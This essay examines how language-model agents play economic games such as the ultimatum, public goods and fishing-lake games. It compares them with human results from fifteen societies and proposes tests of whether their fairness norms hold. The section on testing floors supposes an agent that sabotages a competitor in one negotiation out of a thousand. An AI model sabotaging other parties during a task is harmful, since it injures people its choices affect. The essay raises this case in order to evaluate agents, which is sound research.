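# Whether AI agents' fairness and cooperation norms hold under scarcity and competition

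## The games, and how a language model is made to play them

Economic games are small decision problems with fixed rules that researchers use to measure how people share, cooperate and react to unfair treatment. Each player picks from a few options, and the players' combined choices determine how much money each one receives. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have also run these games with language-model agents, which are large language models that receive a description of a situation, choose actions and see the results. Their interest is partly practical, because shopping assistants already make purchases for users, as Affonso (2026) points out in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, and markets are emerging in which agents bargain on both sides.

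An AI agent that divides $100 evenly with a stranger in a one-off test may act quite differently when it runs one of four boats on a lake where the fish are running out and the other three crews are taking all they can. Much depends on why it split the money evenly. An agent whose goal was an even split might still take only a fair share of the fish, while one that was avoiding retaliation would probably stop doing so once the threat was gone.

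### Five games and what people do in them

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the proposer offers $4 and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps $6; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount because it is better than nothing, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Economists call this backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. But *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that people offered 40% of the sum on average and rejected 16% of offers. In the first ultimatum game experiment, published in 1982, one responder gave up 1.20 German marks rather than let the proposer keep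 2.80.

The dictator game removes the responder's veto, so one player alone decides how to divide the $10. A selfish dictator would keep all of it, but people give away about 28% on average. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes this figure from earlier meta-analysis and uses it as a human benchmark.

A public goods game needs a group. Suppose four players hold 20 points each and can put any number of them into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, whatever each of them put in. One point in the pool therefore becomes 1.6 points, and each player's quarter of that is 0.4. The giver has paid 1 and got back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the other three have gained 1.2 between them. As a formula:

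payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × everyone's contributions together

Each player ends with 32 points if all four contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything ends with 44, and the others end with 24. Whatever the others do, a player earns the most by keeping everything. People typically start by contributing about half, and their contributions then fall. Bin Tareaf's benchmarks for a game with these numbers are 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the tenth.

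The prisoner's dilemma reduces the same conflict to two players and two options. With commonly used payoffs, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more against a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and against a defector (1 rather than 0), so a selfish player always defects. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) add to the definition that mutual cooperation must produce the largest joint total, as it does here, with 6 points against 5 when only one player defects. In games played only once, people cooperate about 37% of the time, according to the meta-analysis that Affonso uses for comparison.

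That average moves with the payoffs, even though a selfish player would defect under all of them. Researchers disagree about why. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies and concluded that the best predictor of cooperation in one-shot games was risk, meaning how much a player loses by cooperating alone. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed only the games in those data that meet both conditions, the effect of risk was no longer significant. Their own experiments, with 1,993 participants, point to efficiency, as people cooperated more when mutual cooperation earned much more than mutual defection. Either way, a change in payoffs can lead someone to cooperate less without making them a less cooperative person.

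Common-pool resource games add a stock that carries over from one round to the next. Suppose four boats fish a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each boat takes 12.5 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and the crews can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 25, they double this season's catch but have nothing afterwards. When only one more season is to come, a selfish crew does best to take all it can now, because a tonne it leaves becomes two that four boats will share, so it gets back only half a tonne. If the crews know how many seasons the game will last, the same reasoning applies to every earlier season too. People who cannot talk to each other usually take more than is best for the group. The dilemma resembles the public goods game, except that here the players' own choices can create the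 shortage.

### Three reasons to share

An even split can come from at least three motives. A player who prefers fair outcomes would divide the money evenly whatever others did. A player who follows a social norm divides it evenly partly because others do so and expect it, and would stop doing so on learning that they don't. A player who cooperates strategically shares out of self-interest, expecting the other side to return the favour or to punish a failure to share.

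Comparing dictator and ultimatum offers helps to isolate the strategic part of an offer. Dictators face no risk of rejection, so whatever proposers offer beyond what dictators give is plausibly meant to avoid rejection. On the averages above, the difference is 12 percentage points of the sum, though this is a rough figure because the averages come from different experiments with different people. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, compared the two games within one study, with real money, and found significantly different results. They concluded that fairness alone could not explain the offers.

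Dictators may still give because of a preference or a norm, and the comparison can't distinguish the two. To separate them, an experimenter has to change what players know about other people while keeping the payoffs the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Social Comparisons in Ultimatum Bargaining*, told responders the average offer before they decided. Proposers then offered more, and responders became more likely to reject an offer of a given size. A norm would explain the change in responders, since they had just learned what was normal. A fixed dislike of earning less than the proposer would not, because an offer of a given size leaves the same gap between the two players whether or not the responder knows the average.

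Repeated play offers another way to study why players cooperate. In one version, the prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs above, another round follows with probability δ, and the opponent plays grim trigger, cooperating until the first defection and then defecting for good. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in every later round, or an expected 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Both come to 6 at δ = 0.5, and above that even a purely selfish player should cooperate. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with the same critical value of 0.5, matched people with a robot that they knew would play grim trigger. They had little reason to be kind to a robot and didn't have to guess how it would play, so calculation is the main remaining explanation for their cooperation.

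When players know which round is the last, they have no strategic reason to cooperate in it. Backward induction extends this reasoning to earlier rounds and predicts defection from the first. People don't fully follow this prediction. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that the settings of the repeated game significantly affect how much people cooperate at the start, which the theory rules out. In the studies that Affonso cites, human cooperation has typically fallen to between 10% and 20% by the final round.

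Affonso ran this last-round test on models that were current in early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro began ten-round cooperation games by cooperating 86.9% of the time, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten, which is close to textbook strategic cooperation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso reads this as a sign that the model treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but concedes that it may simply not apply backward induction to such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 also opened with cooperation almost every time but cooperated in only 4.5% of rounds that followed a defection by its opponent. Some of its opponents were programs that always defect, so part of its decline over the ten rounds probably reflects reciprocity rather than the approaching end.

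Falling cooperation in public goods games also needs careful interpretation, because contributions can fall while the players' rule stays the same. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. Bin Tareaf ran a simple program built on that rule, and its contributions fell from 48% of the endowment to 7% over ten rounds, much like those of human groups. The rule didn't change, but each player saw the others give less and responded to that. Of the eleven language models with complete data in the same game, eight began near the human level and none finished near it. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start.

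### Putting a model into a game

A language model plays a game by reading and writing text. Affonso's prompts have three parts, a structure borrowed from earlier work. The first part gives the rules, including the payoffs in sentences and the total number of rounds. The second lists what both sides chose and earned in each round so far, and the third requests the next choice. The options have neutral names such as "Option J" and "Option F", because a word like "cooperate" might influence the answer, and the software shuffles both the letters and their order. After the model replies, the software reads its choice, works out the payoffs, adds a line to the history and sends the whole text again.

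The history matters because the model usually has no other record of the game. If the experimenter leaves it out, the model plays every round as if it were the first, and neither reciprocity nor reputation can affect its choices. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) criticises many evaluations for treating decisions in isolation like this, and tests whether a memory of earlier rounds brings models closer to human play. Experimenters can also include only part of the history. In the naming game, where agents try to agree on a word, Bin Tareaf's standard setting keeps only the last five interactions.

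Experimenters may also give the model a persona, such as an age, a nationality, an occupation, or a selfish or generous character. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested how personas affected four models from 2024 and 2025 in dictator, ultimatum and public goods games and a game of risk. Personas significantly changed the models' choices in 35.7% of comparisons, and occupations did so more often than other traits. Wang and colleagues advise leaving personas out unless the study is about them. Having the models pick from a list of amounts, instead of naming one freely, also changed their choices significantly in 55% of comparisons.

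Because a model picks its words partly by chance, researchers ask it the same question many times. Wang and colleagues collected 100 valid answers per decision. This repetition shows how consistent one model is under one prompt, but it is not equivalent to testing 100 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave away exactly half as a dictator every time, and each of the four models' answers varied less than human choices did, with spreads of 0.030 to 0.218 compared with 0.231 for people. An average over the runs can hide how little they vary. Researchers also test both sides of a bargain, because a model that gives fairly may not enforce fairness. As a responder, GPT-4o would accept as little as $1 out of $100 in all 100 runs.

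The other player can be a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play), a person, or a fixed program. Affonso had sixteen models play every other model and themselves, and had nine stronger ones play against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Self-play is easy to run and shows what a population of identical agents would do, but it limits the behavior each agent encounters. For example, a model that always offers half never has to respond to a low offer from its copy. Fixed programs avoid this problem but are less realistic opponents.

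Bin Tareaf ran into this limit while checking whether models were repeating what they had read about these games. A responder who turns down a low offer might be weighing the payoffs or repeating a well-known result. To separate the two, Bin Tareaf changed the ultimatum game so that a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points out of 100. Any offer below 40 is then worth refusing, whereas the familiar human cut-off is nearer a third, so responses to offers between 30 and 40 help distinguish the two explanations. In self-play, seven of nine models never received such an offer. Bin Tareaf then gave twelve models a set schedule of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one, the only model in the group with special training in reasoning, put its cut-off in the right place. Another accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing guaranteed 40. All twelve were small enough to run on a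 single consumer graphics card, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues more broadly that models retrieve the textbook solutions of famous games, while people deviate from them because their ability to calculate is limited. The comparison studies Teo collects only partly fit this argument. The textbook solution to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect, but in one of those studies GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. If models are repeating their training text, they may just as easily be repeating advice to be nice.

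Payment is the hardest part of a human experiment to reproduce with a language model. Experimental economists pay participants according to their choices, and payment can change the results. Forsythe and colleagues could replicate their ultimatum game results only when they paid the players, and Oosterbeek and colleagues left unpaid studies out of their averages. A model has no use for money, so researchers either describe an imaginary payment in the prompt ("you will earn one dollar per point") or leave it out. Of twelve published studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four described imaginary payments, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. In a separate test of four models on budgeting tasks, removing the imaginary payment did not substantially change how consistent their choices were, but the test did not measure generosity.

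Researchers therefore raise the stakes for a model by putting a larger number in the prompt, and they represent poverty or hunger by describing it there. A shortage can still have consequences inside a simulation, where a lake that the agents have emptied yields no more points for the rest of the run. But the agents learn of the loss by reading text, just as they learned the rules.

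## How fairness differs between human societies

Until the late 1990s, researchers ran these games almost entirely with university students, who play similarly wherever they study. In the ultimatum game, students' average offer is usually 40% to 45% of the sum, and proposers in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta differed little. Oosterbeek and colleagues also found no regional differences in offers, but responders' behaviour did vary by region.

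In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich got a very different result from the Machiguenga, who clear and farm small plots in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average, their most common offer was 15%, and responders rejected only one offer. The result might have been peculiar to that experiment, so a team of field researchers and economists ran the game in fourteen more societies.

### Offers and rejections in fifteen societies

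*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reports results from 564 pairs of players in societies including foragers, herders and small-scale farmers. The players did not know who their partners were, played once, and divided real money worth at least a day's local wages. The stakes were highest in Lamalera, a whaling community in Indonesia, where each pair instead divided packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages because cash would have looked like gambling.

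Average offers were lowest among the Quichua of Ecuador (25%) and the Machiguenga (26%) and highest in Lamalera (57%). Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society.

Responders differed at least as much. The Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, accepted all 70 offers they received, though nearly half were for 30% of the sum or less. The Aché of Paraguay also rejected no offers, but most of their proposers offered close to half, so few responders received low offers. The Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, rejected 24% of all offers and 43% of offers of 20% or less. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half.

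Proposers may make high offers to avoid rejection rather than to be fair. A proposer who wants only money should pick the offer that earns the most, given how often responders refuse. Henrich and colleagues estimated this income-maximising offer wherever the rejection data allowed. The average offer was higher every time, though for the Hadza and for Sangu farmers in Tanzania the difference could easily be due to chance. Risk aversion is a poor explanation for the other gaps. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, where it would need to be least extreme, proposers would have had to value a 50% chance of keeping $9 out of $10 at no more than four cents for certain.

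Pessimism about refusals is harder to rule out as an explanation for the offers. Proposers didn't know how often others would refuse, and a very pessimistic Machiguenga proposer who cared only about money would have offered 25%, almost exactly the actual average. The predicted and actual offers are just as close for the Mapuche, farmers in Chile.

Dictator games avoid the problem because the recipient can't refuse. The researchers ran them in three societies. Average gifts were 32% among the Tsimane, 31% among the Orma, who herd livestock in Kenya, and 20% among the Hadza. Hardly anyone gave nothing, although that is the most common choice among students. The Orma and the Hadza each gave 13 percentage points less as dictators than they offered in the ultimatum game, but the Tsimane gave only 5 points less. Fear of rejection would produce this pattern, since Tsimane responders never rejected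 an offer, but three societies are too few to establish that it did.

In the public goods games, societies with similar average contributions sometimes played differently. The Tsimane contributed 54% of their money on average, within the 40% to 60% typical of students in games played once. But most students contribute either everything or nothing, while only 1.5% of the Tsimane gave everything and 5% gave nothing.

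### The Orma and the harambee

When an Orma community decides to build a school or a road, its households pay for it through a collection called the harambee, and the community expects richer households to give more. The researchers gave 24 Orma men half a day's wages each and had them play a public goods game in groups of four. They doubled the pool and split it equally, so a player who contributed 10 shillings got 5 of them back. The Orma immediately saw the resemblance to their own collections and named it "the harambee game".

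They also played it that way, contributing 58% on average. A quarter of the players put in everything, and everyone contributed something. Richer men contributed more, and wealth was the only significant predictor in an analysis that also included age, education, income and whether the man was settled or nomadic. An increase of one standard deviation in wealth was associated with an increase of well over half a standard deviation in contributions.

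Wealth made no significant difference to the Orma's offers in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of the harambee. If rich Orma were simply more generous, they should have offered more in both games. Henrich and colleagues therefore suggest that the players first worked out what kind of situation they were in and then applied the rule for it.

The evidence for this is thin, however. The researchers tested for an effect of wealth within societies in twelve sets of data and found one only among the Orma. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Orma result is more believable because the effect runs in the direction the custom requires and the players made the connection themselves.

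Henrich and colleagues also connect how people played the game to everyday life in other societies. Among the Au and Gnau, a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment at an awkward time or in the form of political support. People often refuse such gifts in everyday life, which could explain why they refused generous offers in the game. In Lamalera, a designated person divides each whale into fixed shares for the crew, the sailmaker and others, and 63% of proposers offered exactly half.

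The Aché and the Hadza both hunt and share meat, but the Aché share more willingly. A successful Aché hunter often leaves the animal outside camp for others to find and takes no share of it, and Aché proposers offered 48% on average. Hadza hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters, and they share largely because they fear gossip and ostracism. Hadza proposers offered 33% on average, and Hadza responders were among the most willing to refuse.

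These interpretations came after the results, and an anthropologist who knows a society well could probably find some custom to match almost any pattern of play. In the Aché case, the experimenter also compared the game to the way the Aché divide the fat of hunted animals, to make sure people understood it. Players may have treated the money like meat partly because of this comparison.

### Markets and cooperation as explanations

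To try to explain the differences among all fifteen societies, the researchers scored each one on two scales. The first, payoffs to cooperation, measures how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside their immediate family. It is lowest where families provide for themselves, as among the Machiguenga, and highest in Lamalera, where whaling requires large crews. The second, aggregate market integration, combines how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making takes place above the household level.

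Average offers rose with both scores. The fitted equation, with offers as a percentage of the sum, is:

average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × payoffs to cooperation + 1.2 × market integration

The predicted offer rises by about 13 percentage points from the lowest to the highest cooperation score in the sample, and by 10 or 11 points from the lowest to the highest market score. Together the two scores account for 47% of the variation between societies' average offers. The table shows the equation's predictions for ten of the fifteen societies.

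| Society | Payoffs to cooperation | Market integration | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 1 | 2.75 | 32% | 37% |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 3 | 5 | 38% | 38% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 3 | 4.75 | 38% | 43% |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
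| Orma (Kenya) | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |

The largest prediction error in the table is for the Achuar, who live alongside the Quichua and often marry them. The two peoples have almost the same scores, yet the Achuar offered 18 points more than the Quichua. The experimenter paired players from both groups at random, so proposers from each group faced the same chance of rejection.

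Henrich and colleagues suggest that markets make people offer more to strangers because frequent trade accustoms people to the idea that strangers will cooperate. Yet people who traded more than others did not usually offer more. Wage labour had no significant relation to ultimatum offers in six of the seven societies where the researchers checked; in the seventh, the Orma, wage earners offered significantly more. Tsimane villages differed from each other, but their distance from the nearest market town did not predict how they played.

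One way to reconcile these findings is that markets change a norm the whole community shares. A farmer who never goes to market would still learn the local idea of a decent offer from neighbours who do. Markets could also be a stand-in for something else. Across the fifteen societies, market integration had a correlation of 0.93 with how often people deal with strangers and 0.91 with political complexity, and fifteen cases are too few to separate the effects of variables that move so closely together. The data also can't show whether markets or fairness came first, since people who already treat strangers fairly may find it easier to trade.

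Differences between societies accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual proposers' offers, so most of the variation was between people in the same society. Age, sex, education and relative wealth did not predict offers across the sample after controlling for differences between the groups.

### A second phase, with punishment by bystanders

The team then ran more standardised experiments with 1,762 adults in fifteen populations, some of them new to the project. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) reported how willing people were to give up money to punish unfairness. In the ultimatum game, responders said in advance which offers they would accept, from nothing to the whole sum, so the researchers had an answer even for low offers that few proposers make.

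They also added a game with a bystander. Suppose the first player divides $100 with a second player, who has no say, and the bystander, a third player, receives $50. The third player can pay $10 to take $30 away from the first. If the first player keeps $90 and the third player punishes, they end with $60 and $40, and the second player still has $10. Punishing costs the third player money and earns nothing, so a selfish bystander would never do it.

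In every population, people became more willing to punish as the share given fell from half towards nothing, but the amount of punishment varied greatly. Overall, about two-thirds of bystanders paid to punish a first player who gave nothing. More than 90% did so among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya, but only about 28% among the Hadza and the Tsimane. In the ultimatum game, fewer than 15% of responders in five populations would reject an offer of a tenth of the sum, while more than 60% would in four others.

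Because of these differences, the offer that earned proposers the most on average was 10% in eight of the populations and 50% in two. A proposer who cared only about money and knew the local rejection rates would therefore look stingy in some places and fair in others.

Rejecting generous offers was also more common than the first phase had suggested. In six of the fourteen non-student populations, responders grew more likely to reject offers as offers rose above half the sum. In two of them, about half or more of the responders would have refused the entire sum.

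Populations that punished more also gave more when nobody could punish them. The researchers compared average gifts in the dictator game with the smallest share that bystanders would let someone give without punishing them. Where that minimum was 10 percentage points higher, dictators gave 1.7 to 3.1 points more, depending on the statistical model. The highest estimate comes from the model that accounts for shared history between neighbouring societies. One explanation is that punishment protects norms of sharing from people who would exploit them, and that people raised under such norms come to follow them even when unobserved. The correlation is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because generous societies may punish more simply because they care more about unfairness.

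The project also replaced its market scores with a direct measure of market integration, the percentage of their calories that people buy. Fairness again rose with market integration in a sample of fifteen populations. People who belonged to a world religion, such as Christianity or Islam, played more fairly on some measures but not all. Larger communities punished unfairness more, perhaps because gossip and personal ties restrain people less where they don't all know each other. The researchers conclude that fairness towards strangers partly reflects norms and institutions that developed over human history, not just innate psychology.

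In the more recent *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues similarly conclude that bystanders punish in many societies, and that how this works depends on social and ecological conditions.

### How far to trust the comparisons

Fifteen societies are a small sample for a regression, and some of the samples within them were also small. Henrich and colleagues had only ten pairs of players from each of the two Mongolian groups, the Torguuds and the Kazakhs. To produce the first phase's market and cooperation rankings, the researchers stood in a line, compared the society each had studied with those studied by the people next to them, and swapped places until nobody needed to move.

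To test whether small errors in these rankings mattered, Henrich and colleagues swapped each pair of neighbouring ranks and reran the regressions. The results barely changed, and giving larger samples more weight also made little difference. But the swaps test only small errors, and the Shona's cooperation rank may contain a larger one. *Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004), an earlier account of the project, ranks them at 5, while the 2005 article ranks them at 1. The difference may be a misprint, but it moves the predicted Shona offer from 49% to 40%, when the actual offer was 44%. The measured share of purchased calories is therefore better evidence for the link with markets than the original ranks are.

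Another concern is that the researchers ran the sessions differently. In the first phase, some explained the game to a whole group, while others went from house to house. Some paid people for turning up. In Lamalera, the experimenter showed responders invented offers instead of the real ones, so the four rejections there don't show how people would have responded to the real offers.

Such details probably did not produce the main differences. Henrich used the same procedure with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and got average offers of 26%, 34% and 48%. He knew both the students and the villagers personally, so familiarity with the experimenter is less likely to explain the gap. The second phase set the stake at one day's wages everywhere, used a fixed script in the local language, and required players to answer test questions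 correctly before they could play. It largely reproduced the earlier results for the Au, the Hadza and the Tsimane, which supports the method and suggests that these peoples' ways of playing are fairly stable.

A more serious objection is that a society may be the wrong unit to compare. In the largest Hadza camp, proposers offered 40% on average, compared with 27% in the smaller camps. That 13-point gap within one society is about two-fifths of the gap between the Quichua and the Lamalera. Hadza families also move between camps often, so the camps probably don't have separate cultures that their members grew up in.

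In 2011 Lamba and Mace reported large differences between communities within a single small-scale society, and argued that these contradicted the cross-cultural project. If villages of one people can differ this much, a difference between two peoples might reflect which villages the researchers happened to visit. It might also come from local conditions, such as village size or how often people move, with no difference in culture. Henrich, Richerson and colleagues (2012) replied that the findings extend their own work, which had already described large differences between communities and behaviour that depended on context. They also pointed out that the community effects in Lamba and Mace's data persisted across games and were not just differences between individuals.

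The reply is partly fair, since the 2005 article does report the Hadza and Tsimane differences, but it does not justify giving each people a single number. "The Hadza offer 33%" is an average over camps that play differently, so a different mix of camps would have produced a different figure.

In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter-gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) combined two experimental games with records of what people actually gave each other in several camps of the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. A camp's stability helped predict how its members cooperated. People who expect to stay together have more reason to return favours, so two camps could share the same norms and still behave differently if one is more stable than the other.

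It is also unclear how much anonymous games played once can reveal about people who rarely deal with strangers. The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, in comments reported by The Psychologist, argued that our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew each other. If so, evolution would have had no opportunity to adapt people to anonymous punishment. This is a strong objection to treating the results as direct evidence of how punishment evolved. It matters less for describing present-day norms, though it is a reason to expect players to fall back on habits from ordinary life, as the Orma seem to have done.

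### The human range as a benchmark

So calling an AI agent's behaviour "human-like" means little unless we say which humans. GPT-4o's willingness to accept $1 out of $100 would seem odd to American students, who reject offers of 20% about half the time. It might not seem odd to the Tsimane, who accepted every offer in the first phase and were among the least likely to reject low offers in the second.

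It is harder to find a human society whose answers vary as little as a model's. In the first phase, the most uniform proposers were resettled Shona farmers, and only 69% of them offered an even split. A population of agents that all proposed the same division would be unlike any of these societies, whatever the division was. A comparison with people should therefore include the spread of choices and the reaction to low and high offers, as well as the average.

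Some patterns held across very different ways of life. No society in either phase played as selfish players would, and in all fifteen populations of the second phase, willingness to punish rose as the divider's offer fell from half towards zero. An agent that punished an even split more readily than a greedy one would therefore depart from the human record much more than an agent that never punished anyone, because many people in some of these populations didn't punish either.

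The links with markets, community size and religion are less precise guides. They hold on average across societies, and they come from comparing different peoples, mostly at a single point in their history. We can't infer from them what the Machiguenga would offer ten years after a road reached their villages, or whether the people of Lamalera would still divide the money so generously if the whales stopped coming.

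## What it would mean for an agent's norms to hold

If the whales stopped coming and proposers in Lamalera began offering a third of the money instead of half, their fairness norm might have collapsed, or they might still be following a long-standing custom of sharing generously in good years and less in bad ones. We could not tell which from the offers alone. The same is true of an AI agent that shares less under pressure, so a researcher has to decide in advance what would count as its norms holding.

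Whether an agent's norms hold could be judged by at least four standards. Invariance means the agent makes the same choices when the wording, labels or setting of a game changes but every player's options and rewards stay the same. Appropriate response means that when conditions really change, the agent's choices shift in the same direction and by the same amount as people's do. A floor is a set of acts, such as harming a third party, that the agent refuses under any pressure. Fidelity means the agent does what the person it serves, and the people its choices affect, want from it.

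### Invariance

*Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines when two descriptions of a game are equivalent. Each action in one version must correspond to exactly one action in the other, and each combination of choices must give each player the same payoff in both versions. A prisoner's dilemma can therefore become a story about two shops that either hold their prices or undercut each other, as long as the shops still earn 3 each if both hold, 1 each if both undercut, and so on for the other outcomes.

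To measure invariance, an experimenter puts each description to the model many times and compares how often it picks each action. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in frequency, ignoring their signs. Subtracting it from one gives a stability score:

stability = 1 − ½ × (sum over all actions of |frequency in version A − frequency in version B|)

Suppose a model cooperates 80% of the time in the neutral version and 50% in the shop version. The frequencies of cooperation and defection each differ by 0.3. Half the sum of these differences is 0.3, so stability is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A score of 1 means the model picks each action as often in one version as in the other, and 0 means it never picks in one version any action it picks in the other.

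Chance alone lowers the score a little. A model that cooperates half the time under both descriptions would average about 0.94 with 100 answers to each, even though the wording had no effect on it. Scores built on other distances are not comparable. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which gives the same drop from 80% to 50% a score of about 0.93.

The stability score works badly for amounts because it ignores how far a choice moves. A dictator who always gives $50 in one version and $49 in the other scores 0, the same as one who switches from giving everything to giving nothing. Bin Tareaf uses the Wasserstein distance, which does measure how far choices move, to compare models with people in a game where players pick a number. As a fraction of the $0 to $100 range, the one-dollar change would be a distance of 0.01.

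Some changes that leave the payoffs the same still give a player a reason to choose differently. Bin Tareaf separates changes that present the same information in another form, such as listing two actions in the opposite order, from changes that add content, such as relabelling the actions as acting fairly and exploiting. Reordering the actions can't justify a different choice, but a moral label may tell players what others expect of them, and someone who follows a norm partly because others do should take that into account. The Orma did something similar when they recognised "the harambee game" and played by its rules. So a low score is clear evidence of a fault only when the change carries no information about the other players.

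### Responding to real changes

A model can also get a perfect stability score by ignoring the game, as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out. For example, a model might put 10 of its 20 points into the common pool in every public goods game, whatever the prompt contains. Renaming the game would change nothing, so its stability would be 1. If the experimenter then lowered the multiplier from 1.6 to 0.8, each point in the pool would become 0.8 points for the whole group, and four players who contributed everything would end with 16 points each instead of the 20 they started with. People in this experiment might cut their contributions from 50% to 10%, but the model would still contribute half, which would now make the group poorer.

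A simple subtraction captures the failure:

response gap = change in the model's behaviour − change in people's behaviour

The model's change is 0 and people's is −40 percentage points, so the gap is +40 points. The model passes the test of invariance but fails the test of appropriate response. One model in Bin Tareaf's ultimatum games failed in much the same way, accepting every offer even when refusing paid more.

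The gap doesn't account for a model's starting level. In the public goods benchmark, people's contributions fall from 50% to 15% over ten rounds, a change of −35 points. Gemma 2 9B started at the human level and rose 49 points to 99%, so its gap was 84 points. Qwen3-32B had the smallest gap, 20 points, but only because it fell from 15% to 0%. It was much less generous than people from the start, so researchers need to report levels alongside changes.

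The choice of standard can decide the result, as when every payoff is multiplied by the same number. In theory, this leaves a repeated prisoner's dilemma unchanged, so *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) treats any effect on a model as a violation. It also concedes that human decisions don't obey the theory. If the standard is appropriate response, a model should react to the size of the stakes as much as people do.

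Even a response of the right size leaves open whether the agent's norms have changed. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, try to separate what a model values from how well it pursues it. They assume that it values outcomes according to a formula, which in simplified form is:

value = m × [(1 − a) × own earnings + a × partner's earnings] − q × gap between the two + e × effect on the environment

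The letters m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment. The letter a measures altruism, from 0 (only the model's own earnings count) to 1 (only the partner's do). The researchers estimate these weights together with habits such as planning only one step ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random. If they left out the habits, a model that contributes little because it plans badly would look selfish.

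In one study, three open-weight models, each with about 30 billion parameters, valued a partner's money about as much as their own in simple allocation tasks. The same models showed almost no altruism in a public goods game, a common-pool resource game and a game about averting a shared loss. Their partners could still do well, because a player who averts a shared loss to save its own money also saves the partner's. Someone who saw only how the earnings were divided might therefore have concluded that the models' concern for others had held.

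The result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the partner in these games followed a fixed rule disclosed in the prompt, which may have given the models little reason to be kind to it. The weights also depend on the formula being roughly right, although fitting it to one game did help predict choices in the others. Still, an experiment can show that a fairness norm has survived only if keeping to it requires the agent to give something up.

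### A floor

An average score can hide rare but serious breaches. An agent that sabotages a competitor in one negotiation out of a thousand may still have an almost perfect stability score. Testing a floor therefore means looking for the worst case and counting every breach. If an agent has no breaches in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its breach rate is still about 3%. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand at the same confidence level takes about 3,000 runs without a breach, and those runs cover only the kinds of pressure the tester thought of.

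Anthropic sets such limits for its Claude models and calls them "hard constraints". It argues that these constraints make a model's behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but warns that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. It reserves them for especially high-stakes behaviour.

Economic games show why a floor has to be narrow. In a game where boats fish a shared lake, the floor could ban poisoning a rival's part of the lake, but a ban on all harm to other players would forbid fishing, because every tonne one boat takes leaves less for the others. Nor should the floor ban low offers in the ultimatum game, since a responder who accepts $1 is no worse off than without the offer.

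### Fidelity

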